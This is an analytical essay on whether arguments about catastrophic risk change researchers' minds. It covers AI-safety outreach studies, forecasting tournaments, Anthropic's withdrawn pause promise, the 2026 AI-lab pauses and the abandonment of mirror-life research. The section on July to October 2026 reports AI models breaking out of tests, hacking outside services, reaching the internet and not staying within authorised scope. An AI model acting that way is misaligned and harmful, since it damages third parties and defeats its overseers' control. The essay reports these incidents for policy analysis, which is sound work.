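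The follow-up also relied on people's own reports, sent to Gates, who had paid and interviewed them, so some may have wanted to be polite. The most serious problem is that the study had no control group. Researchers who had never spoken to Gates might also have reported new thoughts about AI risk that summer, for example because of a Google engineer's claim that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, which made news around the world in June 2022. A better study would have randomly assigned half the volunteers to an equally friendly conversation about something else, then compared what the two halves published.

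Arkose, a non-profit that encouraged experienced machine-learning professionals to work on AI safety, later tried to provide some of what Gates's interviewees said they lacked. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held individual calls with 311 of these professionals, lasting 37 minutes on average. Its staff described the risks, suggested research directions related to each person's expertise, and told people about suitable jobs, funding and training.

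Of those who gave feedback immediately afterwards, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to, reported this effect. The true figure is probably between 41% and 78%, since people who found a call useless had less reason to fill in a form. The people Arkose spoke to were also less typical than Gates's interviewees, because they had accepted an invitation to talk about AI safety. Only 2.3% of those invited had responded.

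Right after a call, people can report an intention but haven't yet had time to act on it. Arkose also sent a form six months after each call and said the answers showed people taking a variety of concrete actions. It closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It had kept individual cases private to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't tell how many changed what they worked on.

### Which version of the argument researchers preferred

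Gates presented much the same arguments to everyone, so the interviews can't show whether a different version would have worked better. To look into this, Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked roughly 28 randomly chosen conference authors to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

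The opening of a series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first on all three measures. Steinhardt argues that AI systems can change in kind, not only in degree, as they grow larger. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern methods ranked near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked last. Carlsmith argues step by step that AI systems might seek power and that this could be an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People already worried about AI often admire both Cotra's essay and Carlsmith's talk.

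In their written comments, several readers asked for empirical evidence and disliked the philosophical approaches and the emphasis on existential risk. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and to read texts that were realistic rather than speculative. The interviewees similarly asked for examples in current systems.

The ranking may mean that researchers respond better to a failure argument when it is technical and comes from someone in their field, but it may also reflect that Steinhardt's text claims much less than Carlsmith's. One commenter observed that Steinhardt's text doesn't explicitly claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and barely mentions alignment, which may make it easier to defend. People can be expected to agree more with a weaker claim, and the study can't separate the effect of the claim from the effects of the style and the author. A reader might also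 agree fully with Steinhardt's essay and still see no reason to do anything differently.

The same people read everything in a fixed order, with Steinhardt before Carlsmith and Cotra, so earlier texts may have affected how they judged later ones. They could also see who had written each text. The difference between the top two average scores for liking, 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for a talk by Gates about the interviews, is too small to mean much. A reader of the study calculated that a gap this size would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Gates and Burns presented the work as a small pilot. They measured people's opinions of the texts, but not whether anyone changed their view of the risk or did anything about it afterwards.

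### Paying people to persuade each other

An hour's interview or an afternoon's reading may be too short to change a considered opinion. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months to persuade each other. They also had a financial reason to do so, because the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 of the 169 participants were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. They forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

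The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives. The tournament measured only beliefs.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project. The two groups were meant to work together to find out why they disagreed. The institute reports that, at the end, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

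These figures are medians, which started at 25% and 0.10%. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. The journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), describes the work in its subtitle as an exploration of the limits of such collaborations.

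Measuring changes in belief in percentage points can make sceptics look more stubborn than they are. Suppose both groups had met an argument for catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 6, the same as the checked counterexample in the worked example. By Bayes' rule, the concerned group should have gone from 20% to 60%, but the sceptics only from 0.12% to about 0.7%. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the argument would have had to be about 200 times as likely to arise in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A verbal argument about an unprecedented event is unlikely to be that strong.

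The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would report that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Their disagreement seemed to come more from different views of how quickly the world changes. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as a large fall in population, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

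Track records haven't settled the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, so neither group has much reason to defer to the other.

Gates's finding that half the interviewees felt a lasting effect may differ from the results of the tournament and its sequel for two reasons. First, most of the interviewees had never heard of alignment, whereas participants in the sequel were included because they already held firm and opposed opinions, which months of good arguments in both directions changed very little. Second, an interviewee could answer yes after a tiny change, while the forecasters had to put a number on theirs.

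### When the evidence is an experiment

Researchers respond more readily to a measured result in their own field. In the 2010s, large teams of psychologists repeated well-known experiments, and many of the original findings didn't hold up. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues (2021) asked research psychologists what they believed about various effects before and after four of these projects reported results.

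The psychologists tended to change their beliefs in the right direction, and by about as much as they had predicted. But the change was smaller than it should have been, by a Bayesian calculation, if they trusted the new results. Suppose, for example, that a psychologist thinks a breathing exercise raises scores on a memory test by 10 points, and twenty laboratories then find a rise of 1 point. If she trusts those results, her new estimate should be close to 1.

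McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that personal investment made psychologists less willing to change their beliefs, or that they judged a replication more harshly when its result was unwelcome. This gives little support to the obvious explanation that people protect work they have a stake in. The finding is encouraging for anyone who brings experimental evidence against an approach, and it fits how the DeepMind team responded to its own tests of sparse autoencoders.

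The comparison with the AI studies is loose because the people and the questions were different. A replication tests a narrow question and produces a numerical result, and psychologists know how to judge the method. Nobody can yet run the equivalent experiment on an AI executive with the power to take over, so the people Gates interviewed had much less evidence to judge by. McDiarmid and colleagues also measured beliefs, not what psychologists chose to study next.

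## Anthropic's promise to pause, and the stoppages of 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful AI whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its main argument was that one company stopping alone would not make the world safer. Within six months, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems, and OpenAI had paused some of its training.

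### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build more capable models before it could meet the requirements for them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy drew on a framework that Paul Christiano was developing with ARC Evals, a team at his Alignment Research Center that later became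 the independent evaluator METR.

A model can gain dangerous abilities halfway through training, so Anthropic needed a warning before that happened. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computation the model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning from 10 units onward. A model that passed at 9 units would be tested again at 36, still well short of 60. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place.

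Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It foresaw substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote, it wrote that danger from other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous.

It was less clear how firmly Anthropic had bound itself. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote only that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. It could also amend the policy with its board's approval. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level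 without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) concluded from that clause that all the commitments had been conditional in principle.

### The argument about competitors

Anthropic dropped the promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy argues that if one developer paused to install protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

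This is a very clear failure argument against pausing alone. Anthropic claimed only that a lone pause "could" leave the world less safe, and wrote that the situation had not yet arisen. Its evidence was mostly judgement about what competitors would do. Others shared that judgement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

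In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added reasons drawn from two and a half years of using the policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests weren't strong enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company might therefore have had to pause on evidence that would convince nobody else. It also expected to need some protections at higher levels that no single company could provide. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard of security against theft by the most capable attackers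 "currently not possible".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a reason less flattering to the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed would require a pause or slowdown that could do the company extreme damage. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short, though he didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call.

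Karnofsky also thought that pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thought some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he denied that they were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gladly stop if the others did. He accepted that circumstances might arise in which Anthropic should pause alone, and had listed some in a private document, but he had little confidence that he could define them well enough to make a promise.

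Anthropic kept its existing protections and replaced the promise with public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often be unable to establish the facts about competitors on which both conditions depend.

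### The critics' answer

Throughout the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain measures alone. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim replied that "will not" was more accurate. He accepted that if OpenAI is going to release something dangerous anyway, Anthropic may not make matters much worse by doing the same. But he argued that nothing prevented Anthropic from stopping, and that it had decided the sacrifice was too great. On that reasoning, no voluntary promise would survive once keeping it required a large sacrifice.

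Other critics cared more about the people who had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, collected their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Odysseus. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic quoted the sentence about pausing and called the criticism lazy. But an earlier critic had correctly written in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that the company was unlikely to make one.

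Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to keep the promise merely because it had made it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking its word. A company that gains trust by making a promise has still benefited from that trust, even if it later explains why the promise was unwise.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, initially opposed the change but came to support it. They saw three options for a company that couldn't install the required protections in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, which they preferred. They also argued that if the real obstacle is that companies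 can't act alone, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should be campaigning hard for regulation that binds all of them, and its efforts seemed to fall short of that.

### An argument that suits its audience

METR had raised the argument about competitors in 2023, in its first post about policies of this kind, and Anthropic had rejected a similar argument in its footnote that year. By 2026, nobody had made the argument clearer or much easier to check. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, which is a legitimate reason to reconsider. But keeping the promise was also about to become a heavy burden, and much of it would fall on the people judging the argument if they rejected it.

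Suppose a company in Anthropic's position would accept the argument in 95% of cases where it is sound and in 80% of cases where it isn't, because accepting it saves money either way. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.2, the same as for the vague doubt in the worked example. Anthropic's acceptance would then be almost no evidence that the argument is right, and an outsider would have to judge the reasoning directly.

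However, Anthropic did not rush to use the argument. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year of what he described as long and effortful work. The company was also willing to lose money over a principle. In the week it dropped the promise, it was refusing a Pentagon demand to allow its models for all lawful uses, which put a $200 million contract at risk. Losing one contract, though, is a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to train new models. The dispute might also explain why Anthropic dropped the promise that week, but a source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* denied any connection.

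Yudkowsky and Soares also offered a clear mechanism, supported mainly by judgement about a situation nobody has yet faced, but they asked developers to stop, and no laboratory did. The argument about competitors had similar evidence but supported carrying on, and it changed policy at Anthropic, a leading company. Convenience probably explains a good deal of this, but not everything, because Anthropic could check parts of the argument against its own experience, such as how ambiguous the biology tests were. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training, as Futurism reported. This was an untested prediction about other companies.

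Karnofsky also predicted that no leading AI company would, on its own, slow its development significantly because of a policy like this one.

### July to October 2026

The events of the following summer and autumn ran as follows:

- July: OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).
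- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.
- 7 August: OpenAI slowed work on a coming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" abilities in cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- 18 August: OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.
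- 28 August: OpenAI restarted the large run under new security requirements, but still held back some smaller experimental ones, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- 31 August: Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.
- 3 September: OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, starting with a limited set of organisations.
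- 20 September: One of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.
- 28 September: Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.
- 1 October: OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

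None of these measures stopped a whole company. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations. It released Astra two days after classifying it as its first model with critical cyber abilities, though the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported on 10 August that OpenAI intended to release the model eventually, so the delay was never a decision against releasing it.

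In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a narrower halt of its own.

Before resuming training in October, OpenAI changed how it trains its models. It barred internet access, used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and repaired the weaknesses they found. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting safeguards in use. They had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations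 about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### What the 2023 letter had asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, during which laboratories and independent experts would agree on shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

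No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. The following month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

The letter warned that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control the systems they were racing to build. It didn't identify a step where a particular laboratory's safety method would fail, so as criticism of any one company's plan, it was closer to a vague doubt than to a failure argument. A sceptical manager could not have checked it by the end of the week, or said what finding would show that the pause had lasted long enough.

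In July 2026 OpenAI had a different kind of evidence, because its models had entered other companies' systems. Engineers could look for the faults that had allowed this, repair them and test the repairs, and the company could tell roughly when the work would be finished. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a seventh of what the letter asked of every laboratory, and each covered only part of the company's work.

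### Whether the incidents caused the pauses

The timing is consistent with the incidents having caused the pauses. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the September pause began on the day a model reached the internet. OpenAI gave the incidents as reasons at the time, even though admitting that its own models had caused them could hurt the company. In its August statement, it also gave rapid progress in its research as a reason.

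OpenAI slowed Astra on 7 August for a different reason. It said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards once the company could not rule out that the model had critical abilities. Anthropic credits its own first policy with encouraging OpenAI to adopt that framework. If so, an argument from 2023, that companies should decide in advance which findings will make them stop, led OpenAI to slow a model six months after Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise. OpenAI also declared the uncomfortable finding despite the pressure Karnofsky had described, but it faced a delay of weeks, whereas Anthropic had feared a pause of years.

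Ordinary security duties also explain part of the August pause. A company whose software has broken into five outside services has to contain it to protect the victims and its own legal position, whatever its managers think about alignment. Most of the work OpenAI described was security work: isolating its training systems, controlling their network connections and monitoring them more closely. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training, which a security team would not normally do after a breach.

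Political pressure is harder to assess. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, which suggests that nobody ordered it to. Earlier in the year Anthropic had described a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules. By September scrutiny had increased, because Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's account of the model that reached the internet fits the pause's starting date better, but fear of Congress may have made the pause broader.

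Employees may have pushed for restraint as well. Axios quotes the founder of another AI company as saying that researchers across the industry were worried. It also reports that the leading companies had jointly signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and that they preferred the word "pacing" to "pausing". Staff may have been behind the letter, but because the companies signed it willingly, it is weak evidence that employees forced them to do anything.

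Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. The essay came too late to have caused the August pauses. It may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause eight days later without looking weak, but an incident on the day of that pause is a much simpler explanation.

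OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a laboratory will give up something valuable over a problem it can see. According to the report, OpenAI shelved the model because of a result from its own tests, so the case is more like DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders than a reaction to an accident. It also fits Wei Dai's claim that company leaders hold back a system while a problem they understand appears unsolved. The release of GPT-6 Astra fits that claim less well, because OpenAI understood that model's cyber abilities and released it with restrictions.

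Incidents had more effect than the 2023 letter, but the pauses they required were shorter. A laboratory loses little by spending two weeks fixing a known fault, and competitors have hardly any time to overtake it. In the worked example, a team with an easy alternative should switch even on weak evidence. OpenAI had both strong evidence and an easy alternative, so its pauses don't show which mattered more. No leading laboratory has yet stopped for six months in response to an argument or an incident.

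Karnofsky's prediction therefore still holds, if only because of the word "significantly". OpenAI did slow a model because its policy required it to, but released the model less than a month later. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and seriously hurt itself by doing so. Anthropic's halt of several weeks to some of its training environments is probably too small to meet those conditions.

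## Mirror life: biologists who gave up a goal before any accident

In 2024, several biologists gave up the goal of creating mirror life, although nobody had made any and nothing had gone wrong. By contrast, OpenAI paused in 2026 after its models had broken into other companies' systems.

Mirror life would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and life mostly uses only one. Some researchers wanted to build mirror cells to learn why, and to manufacture drugs that the body would not quickly break down.

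### An old warning and a new grant

In 1992 chemists announced the first large mirror-image protein. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski of Purdue University replied in a letter that mirror life, if it escaped, would have "a built-in immunity to attack" from normal life. They told chemists to think the matter through before starting and to expect trouble from their peers. McCarty and Moorhouse quote the letter in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

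The letter gave a clear mechanism, but it had little effect. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that synthetic biologists didn't seriously weigh the threat at the time. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told Ornes that twenty years ago it was "almost a solely theoretical argument".

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest daring projects to the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells. He said no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

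The foundation then gave five researchers $4 million over four years. The researchers considered the risks, and Dillon's *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* describes their plan for a bioethics advisory panel led by a sociologist. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the aim was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Later critics of mirror life accepted that scientists might one day construct such cells, but argued that the effort to deploy them safely would fail.

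### The search for a flaw

Also in 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological dangers, including mirror life. He grew more worried as he read, but he wasn't an expert in most of the fields involved. In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman at a restaurant near Washington, hoping Relman would tell him he had missed something.

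Relman couldn't find the mistake, so he asked leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to find it. "At every turn, that did not happen", he told Ornes. By late 2023 a larger group was asking experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who held part of the 2019 grant.

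Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, heard the claim in 2024 and was not worried at first. Mammals can make antibodies against any shape, he reasoned, so "Who cares if it's a mirror?" He then looked at what has to happen before the body makes antibodies. Cells must detect and seize the invader, using receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed and may not fit a mirror microbe. If the receptors don't fit, the body may not make antibodies against the microbe.

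This kind of checking is better evidence than one worried scientist's opinion, because each specialist could test the part of the argument they understood. But experts who weren't persuaded had no reason to join the group, so its growth doesn't show how many heard the argument and rejected it.

### What the authors claimed

In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Science*, with a technical report of 299 pages. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that mirror bacteria could infect many species and spread through the environment. Each step has a different kind of support:

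| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Immune systems would respond weakly | Experiments on mirror proteins, which resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display and don't reliably trigger antibodies |
| Viruses and other natural enemies would leave mirror bacteria alone | Inference from the way these enemies recognise or digest their prey |
| Mirror bacteria could grow outside a laboratory | Knowledge that some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients with no left- or right-handed form |
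| They might escape | A record of accidents, even at high-security laboratories |
| Nobody could stop them once they had spread | Judgement about how widely people could deploy countermeasures |

Nobody has observed a whole mirror bacterium in an animal or a pond, and the only direct way to do so would be to make one. So although the experiments support the first step, they can't establish that the whole sequence would occur.

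Adamala and 37 colleagues stated some claims more confidently than others. They wrote that mirror bacteria "would be" resistant to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, but only that the bacteria "may be" resistant to many other predators and to most natural antibiotics. Szostak was even firmer about the viruses, saying in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure". Adamala's group wrote that it "cannot rule out" the worst case, lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. The group called its analysis "necessarily uncertain" and said that most of its members had initially been sceptical. McCarty and Moorhouse found "may" and "possible" hundreds of times in the technical report.

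Researchers could sign the article without thinking disaster was likely. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah and one of the 38 signers, has said that a mirror organism would most probably starve.

The argument is weak, in the sense used here, as a claim about what would happen, because the authors said only that mirror bacteria might cause a catastrophe. Their recommendations were much firmer. They wanted nobody to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they wanted funders to refuse to pay for attempts.

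A small probability can justify such a firm recommendation if the harm is large enough. If there were one chance in a thousand that a mirror bacterium would escape and kill 1% of humanity, the expected loss would be about 80,000 lives. Adamala and colleagues saw little benefit to weigh against the risk, since people can make mirror-image drugs without mirror bacteria.

An obvious compromise is to make a mirror bacterium that can survive only in the laboratory. The scientists who warned against mirror life replied that evolution or human error could undo such a safeguard, and that someone could deliberately leave it out. Even if the first makers handled their cell safely, others would still be able to learn from it how to make a dangerous one. Without this reply, the researchers could have kept their goal and merely added precautions.

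### Who stopped

According to the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative Research* page, Adamala's share of the grant ran from September 2020 to August 2024. She and her colleagues chose not to renew it, which ended her laboratory's work on mirror cells about three months before the article appeared.

Adamala told Ornes she wished that she and her colleagues had seen the danger all at once, over coffee one afternoon, "but that's not what happened". She was embarrassed that other people had raised the risks first. Nathan Labenz, introducing her on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*, emphasised experimental data suggesting that mirror molecules evade immune systems. If he is right, she was responding to data as well as reasoning, though the data concerned molecules and not living cells.

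Glass began to worry in early 2024, when Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him to go through the arguments. "At first I thought, This can't be real", he said. He came to fear that much of his work over the previous 20 years could be helping to cause a catastrophe. Adamala and Glass wrote in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that both had been excited about mirror life but changed their minds when they learned how deadly it might be.

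Four of the five researchers named on the 2019 grant, Adamala, Irene Chen, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, signed the *Science* article. The fifth, Jonathan Karr, did not, but that doesn't show he disagreed. Two of the article's 38 signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

Adamala's grant was due to end anyway, and the pandemic had delayed the work, so her group hadn't got far. These circumstances alone probably don't explain her decision, because researchers who run out of money usually look for more. The grant-holders instead asked funders not to support the goal, which made it much harder for them to return to it. The conversations also came before the grant ended, and nobody has pointed to an accident or an order to stop.

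A letter had warned of the danger in 1992, but researchers still started work in 2019, when not starting would have been even easier than stopping was in 2024. This suggests that a plausible mechanism was not enough to persuade them. By 2024, immunologists had examined the danger in detail, and chemists and cell biologists had learned how far each other's work had advanced. Glass thinks the separation between their fields had hidden this from all of them. The argument became stronger at the same time as mirror life came to seem closer, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decision to stop.

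### From scientists to funders and the United Nations

After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless later research convincingly showed that the risks would not be severe. Geneticists had also met at Asilomar in 1975, to discuss the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms, and had accepted temporary limits on their work. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the 1975 meeting, often remembered as a triumph of scientific responsibility, was "incredibly messy and human", and that the participants began to set guidelines only after lawyers had mentioned liability.

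Further discussions followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Participants in the Manchester conference discussed where to limit research but reached no concrete result. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, and UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on the risks.

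The effort continued through the autumn. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, describes a July RAND strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and an international conference in Singapore on 28 September. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in Singapore's The Straits Times, called for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

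Most of this amounts to advice, and a foundation can enforce only its own grant policy. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address the risk, told Ornes that scientists and policymakers still had to decide how much research to permit and who would enforce the limits. The fund receives money from Coefficient Giving, whose support for Esvelt helped start the inquiry. One philanthropic organisation has therefore had an unusually large part in both raising the alarm and spreading it, though that doesn't make the biology wrong.

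### Researchers who think the alarm is exaggerated

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and not survive well. He also saw little reason to raise an alarm so early. He later told Ornes that harm from mirror life was about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted people to keep studying it.

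Adamala and colleagues had accepted that mirror bacteria would struggle to use many natural nutrients, but they thought that having fewer predators might outweigh this in some environments. Neither side can measure which effect is larger without the organism, and the answer could differ between a lake and a human lung.

Other critics dispute the step with the best experimental support. Some natural sugars called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in microbes that cause disease, and the immune system can recognise both. If it handles other mirror molecules as well, mirror bacteria would be less dangerous than the 38 feared. These critics want experiments on how the immune system responds to isolated mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Adamala and colleagues also suggested such research, but they don't say in the *Science* article which results would be reassuring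 enough to change their recommendation.

Esvelt thinks nobody has seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could destroy everything. He thinks work towards it should pause, perhaps for good, and says a risk to the entire future of humanity is "not worth any small fraction of the economy". His position goes further than the article he signed, which called widespread harm plausible. It also assumes that people would lose only that small fraction if the work stopped, which some chemists dispute.

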